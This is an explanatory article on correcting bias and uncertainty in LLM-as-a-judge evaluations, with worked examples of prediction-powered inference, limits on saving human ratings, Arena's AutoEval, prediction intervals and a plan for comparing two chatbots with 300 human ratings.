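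Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. With simple prompts, no model passed on MT-Bench comparisons rated by three experts, although GPT-4o did at least as well as a randomly chosen expert on 77% of items. Each expert had rated only about 82 comparisons, so this failure doesn't show that GPT-4o was worse than the experts.

On a set of emotional-support replies to queer young people, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini passed overall. But raters answered ten separate questions about each reply, and sensitivity was the only one on which all the models passed. Only one or two models passed on each of five other questions, and none passed on the remaining four. The models often failed on questions that required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context. An evaluator who needs a score for one criterion should therefore run the test on that criterion.

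Having too few ratings makes this test harder to pass, which is safer than making it too easy. A judge can also fail because the raters disagree too much with each other. Because the test treats each item separately, a judge that makes no more mistakes than a person could pass even if all its mistakes favour the same chatbot.

### Correcting a judge's win rate

Prediction-powered inference corrects this kind of bias by combining many judge verdicts with a few human ratings. Suppose the judge compares Alder's and Birch's answers to 10,300 requests, and people compare the answers to 300 of these requests, chosen at random.

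1. On the 10,000 comparisons without human ratings, the judge gives Alder a win rate of 0.58.
2. On the other 300, the judge gives Alder 0.57 and people give it 0.52.
3. The judge therefore overrates Alder by about 0.57 − 0.52 = 0.05.
4. The corrected win rate is 0.58 − 0.05 = 0.53.

The 300 requests have to be drawn at random from the same kind of requests as the rest. If people rated only short answers, the evaluator would measure the judge's bias on short answers and wrongly assume it was the same for long ones.

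The standard error of the corrected win rate is

√(V_J / N + V_D / n).

N is the number of comparisons with only a judge verdict, and n is the number with both a judge verdict and a human verdict. V_J is the variance of the judge's verdicts, where a win for Alder counts as 1 and a loss as 0. V_D is the variance of the difference between the human and judge verdicts on the same comparison.

If the judge and the human raters agree on 85% of the 300 comparisons, V_D is 0.15 − 0.05² = 0.1475. The standard error is √(0.2436 / 10,000 + 0.1475 / 300) = 0.023, which gives a margin of error of 4.5 points. The 300 human ratings alone would have a margin of 5.7 points, so adding the judge makes the estimate more precise. At 65% agreement, the margin with the judge is 6.7 points, which is worse than using the human ratings alone.

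The remedy is to give the judge less weight when it agrees poorly with people. Write H for the human win rate, J_n for the judge's win rate on the same n comparisons and J_N for its win rate on the other N. The weighted estimate is

H + λ × (J_N − J_n).

With λ = 1, this is the correction above, 0.52 + (0.58 − 0.57) = 0.53. With λ = 0, it uses only the human ratings. The weight that gives the smallest error is

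λ = r × (S_H / S_J) / (1 + n / N),

where r is the correlation between human and judge verdicts, and S_H and S_J are their standard deviations. For the two levels of agreement, the results are:

| Agreement | Correlation r | Best weight λ | Weighted estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.30 | 0.29 | 52.3% | 5.4 points |
| 85% | 0.70 | 0.69 | 52.7% | 4.1 points |

After the correction, the data don't show which chatbot people prefer. Using the judge alone, an evaluator would have reported 58% for Alder with a margin of error of 1 point, which would have looked like a clear win.

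### How many human ratings a judge can save

With unlimited judge verdicts and the best weight, each human rating is worth 1 / (1 − r²) ratings. The table applies this to 300 ratings:

| Correlation r | Value of each rating | Equivalent human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 330 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 400 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 588 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 1,579 |

The correlation can be low even with an excellent judge, because no judge can predict every voter's taste. In the earlier example, a judge that always picked the more popular response agreed with 65% of single votes. Its correlation with those votes is only 0.23, so it would make 300 votes about as informative as 316. The same judge could identify the more popular chatbot from very few comparisons, but the evaluator needs human ratings to know that the judge picks the more popular response.

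Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method saves more human ratings than this one when verdicts are binary, people rate a random sample, and the method doesn't use the content of the requests. Their main theorem covers strong candidates, meaning those that succeed at least as often as the judge agrees with the human reference. If the judge agrees at least half the time, r² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at most double the value of the human ratings, however many verdicts it adds.

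A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of human ratings needed. Suppose a chatbot answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge is right about 90 of the answers. If the judge accepts every answer, it provides no information. If it finds all 10 wrong answers but also rejects 10 correct ones, r² is 0.44 and each human rating is worth 1.8 ratings without a judge.

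The theorem does not cover the comparison between Alder and Birch, because people preferred Alder 52% of the time and both example judges agreed with people more often than that. The formula for the saving still applies, and a judge with 90% agreement would make each human rating worth about 2.8 ratings. The theorem would apply if a chatbot won 80% of its comparisons and the judge agreed with people 75% of the time. The theorem limits how much human work a judge can save, but it doesn't imply that the judge's uncorrected ranking is wrong.

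Tests with models from 2023 and 2024 gave similar or smaller savings. On MT-Bench with GPT-4 as the judge, the best possible saving was always below a factor of two, though it came close for some candidates. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the saving from binary verdicts exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

Larger savings are possible when judging is easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the candidate, the limit on savings rises from twofold to fourfold. Giving the judge a reference answer or training it specially might achieve this. Using the judge's probability for each answer instead of a plain yes or no also helped in the tests.

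### Reusing human ratings for new chatbots

Prediction-powered inference needs new human ratings for each comparison. An alternative is to measure the judge's error rates once and apply them to later candidates. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. If it accepts 66% of a new chatbot's answers, the share g of good answers follows from

0.9g + 0.3(1 − g) = 0.66,

which gives g = 0.60.

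*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* uses error rates in this way and calculates confidence intervals that account for the uncertainty from the small human sample. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* reports that a correction based on only five human-labeled datasets reduced the largest error to 1.2%, about half that of the best combination of 14 judges.

This method fails if the judge's error rates differ between chatbots. Suppose the judge accepts 50% of bad answers from its own model family. A related chatbot with 60% good answers would then get 74% of its answers accepted, and the correction would wrongly estimate that 73% of its answers are good. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a method that can allow for different error rates in different groups of outputs, which reduces the problem if the evaluator knows which groups matter.

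With no human ratings at all, the number of points on the scale makes a difference. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, show that accept-or-reject scores can reveal the correct order of the candidates, though not their true scores. This requires a judge with the same error rates for every candidate and a tendency to accept good answers more often than bad ones. With three or more points, even unlimited data may not reveal the order. Suppose a judge scores 100 answers from each of two chatbots:

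| Chatbot | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| Birch | 30 | 40 | 30 |

Alder and Birch both average 2.0 from the judge. If the judge's only fault is that it gives a 2 to half of the answers that deserve a 3, the true averages are 2.1 for Alder and 2.3 for Birch, so Birch is better. If it instead gives a 2 to half of the answers that deserve a 1, the true averages are 1.9 for Alder and 1.7 for Birch, so Alder is better. Human raters could find out which mistake the judge is making by rating a sample of the answers that got a 2.

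### Provisional ratings and prediction intervals

Old human votes can also train a model to predict new ones. Arena does this with AutoEval, which ranks a new chatbot in under an hour. AutoEval is not a prompted judge. It is a reward model that Arena trained on millions of comparisons by its users. It works in four steps:

1. Arena draws requests and responses from its live comparisons.
2. The new chatbot answers the same requests, and its answers replace one response in each pair.
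3. The reward model scores both responses and converts the difference into a probability, which counts as a partial vote.
4. Arena combines these partial votes with human votes on other chatbots and calculates ratings in the usual way.

Arena labels the rating "AutoEval" and updates it when enough people have voted. The human votes therefore have the last word.

To test the method, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to rate chatbots released afterwards. The rank correlation between these ratings and those from live votes was above 0.98. In a test with more than 40 chatbots, AutoEval identified the better chatbot in over 90% of pairs more than 10 rating points apart, and in all pairs more than 15 points apart. With a 10-point gap, the better chatbot's expected win rate is only about 51.4%.

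These results don't carry over to prompted judges. Arena trained the reward model on the same kind of votes it was tested on, and the model predicted them 8–10% more accurately than Gemini 3 and GPT-5 did as judges. It would probably be less accurate for users whose tastes differ from those of Arena's voters. Arena also has to keep training it on recent votes, because users' preferences change.

Evaluators who use a prompted judge can instead estimate how far its ratings might be from human ones. Kargi and Salinas had eight judges compare responses from 55 chatbots that already had human ratings. The judges mostly ranked the chatbots well, but they rated strong chatbots too high and weak ones too low, with an average error of 45.9 points. One reason was that a narrow win (9 to 8) counted as much as a clear one (8 to 2).

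They therefore converted each score difference d into a win probability,

1 / (1 + e^(−βd)),

and chose β to fit the human votes on other chatbots. With β = 0.5, a one-point lead counts as a 62% chance of winning and a four-point lead as 88%. This reduced the average error to 17.9 points and hardly changed the order.

The next step is a prediction interval, a range that should contain the new chatbot's human rating 90% of the time:

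1. For each of 27 chatbots with human ratings, divide the size of the judge's error by the standard error of the judge's rating.
2. Sort the 27 results and take the 26th smallest.
3. Multiply this number by the standard error of the new chatbot's rating, then add the result to that rating and subtract it to get the two ends of the interval.

If the 26th result is 3 and the new chatbot's standard error is 12 points, the interval extends 36 points in each direction. In the tests, the intervals contained the human rating 92% to 96% of the time, and they were typically 74 to 143 points wide in total, depending on the judge.

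The new chatbot needs no human votes, but even the narrowest intervals are too wide to separate closely ranked chatbots. The 90% guarantee also assumes that the new chatbot resembles the old ones, and it holds only on average, so a judge could still be consistently wrong about its own model family.

### Sending doubtful verdicts to people

Another way to save human work is to have people review only the verdicts the judge is unsure about. *End-to-End Chatbot Evaluation with Adaptive Reasoning and Uncertainty Filtering* (Dang, Le and Nguyen, 2026) applies this to a chatbot that answers questions about Vietnamese news. The judge assesses each answer in several reasoning steps and gives a confidence score for each step. The software multiplies these scores and sends the verdict to a person if the product is below a threshold.

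If the steps in a judge's reasoning have confidences of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, their product is 0.65, so with a threshold of 0.7 the verdict would go to a person. But multiplying also penalises long reasoning, since five steps at 0.9 give 0.59, while two give 0.81.

Human raters who check only the judge's doubtful verdicts will miss its confident mistakes. Their ratings also can't replace the random sample in prediction-powered inference, because the judge is probably wrong more often on doubtful cases than on the rest. Dorner and colleagues point out that leaving out uncertain verdicts can also bias an evaluation if the judge's uncertainty depends on how well the candidate performs.

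### A plan for 300 human ratings

Suppose a team wants to know whether users prefer Alder or Birch, and can pay for 300 ratings. For each rating, a user must choose the better of two anonymous responses. The team decides in advance to replace Birch with Alder only if the whole 95% interval for Alder's win rate is above 50%.

The team collects 10,300 real requests and chooses a judge from a third company. It tests the judge by repeating calls, swapping the two responses and including deliberately broken responses. Judging every pair once in random order would cost between $3 and $75 at the prices Lukassen and colleagues measured, so judge verdicts are not scarce.

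The team uses the first 40 human ratings to improve the judge's prompt. It reads the cases where the judge and the users disagree, revises the prompt, and then makes no further changes to it. It excludes these 40 ratings from the final estimate because it has fitted the prompt to them.

The other 260 ratings each cover a different request, chosen at random. Several ratings per request would show how much users disagree, but would give a less precise win rate. The alternative annotator test would use at least 150 ratings, and would show whether the judge can replace a rater, not what the win rate is.

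Users prefer Alder in 144 of the 260 comparisons (55.4%). The judge prefers it in 152 of the same comparisons (58.5%) and in 61.0% of the other 10,000. The judge and the users agree on 196 of the 260, so their correlation is 0.50 and the best weight is 0.49. The weighted estimate is 55.4 + 0.49 × (61.0 − 58.5) = 56.6%.

| Evidence | Alder's win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 61.0% | 60.0% to 62.0% |
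| Users alone | 55.4% | 49.3% to 61.4% |
| Users and judge | 56.6% | 51.4% to 61.9% |

The team can replace Birch. Under the team's rule, the 260 human ratings alone would not have justified this, but combining them with the judge's ratings gives an estimate about as precise as 340 human ratings would. If the interval had still included 50%, the team could have bought more ratings or kept Birch.

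A team that wants to check Alder for dangerous replies should divide the ratings differently and use experts. Suppose the judge flags 200 of 10,000 replies, and experts rate a random sample of 100 flagged replies and 200 unflagged ones. If they find 60 dangerous replies in the flagged sample and one in the unflagged sample, the team would estimate 120 dangerous replies among all 200 flagged and 49 among the 9,800 unflagged. But the estimate of 49 depends on a single reply. Even if the experts found no dangerous replies in the unflagged sample, up to about 1.5% of all unflagged replies, or 147, could still be dangerous.
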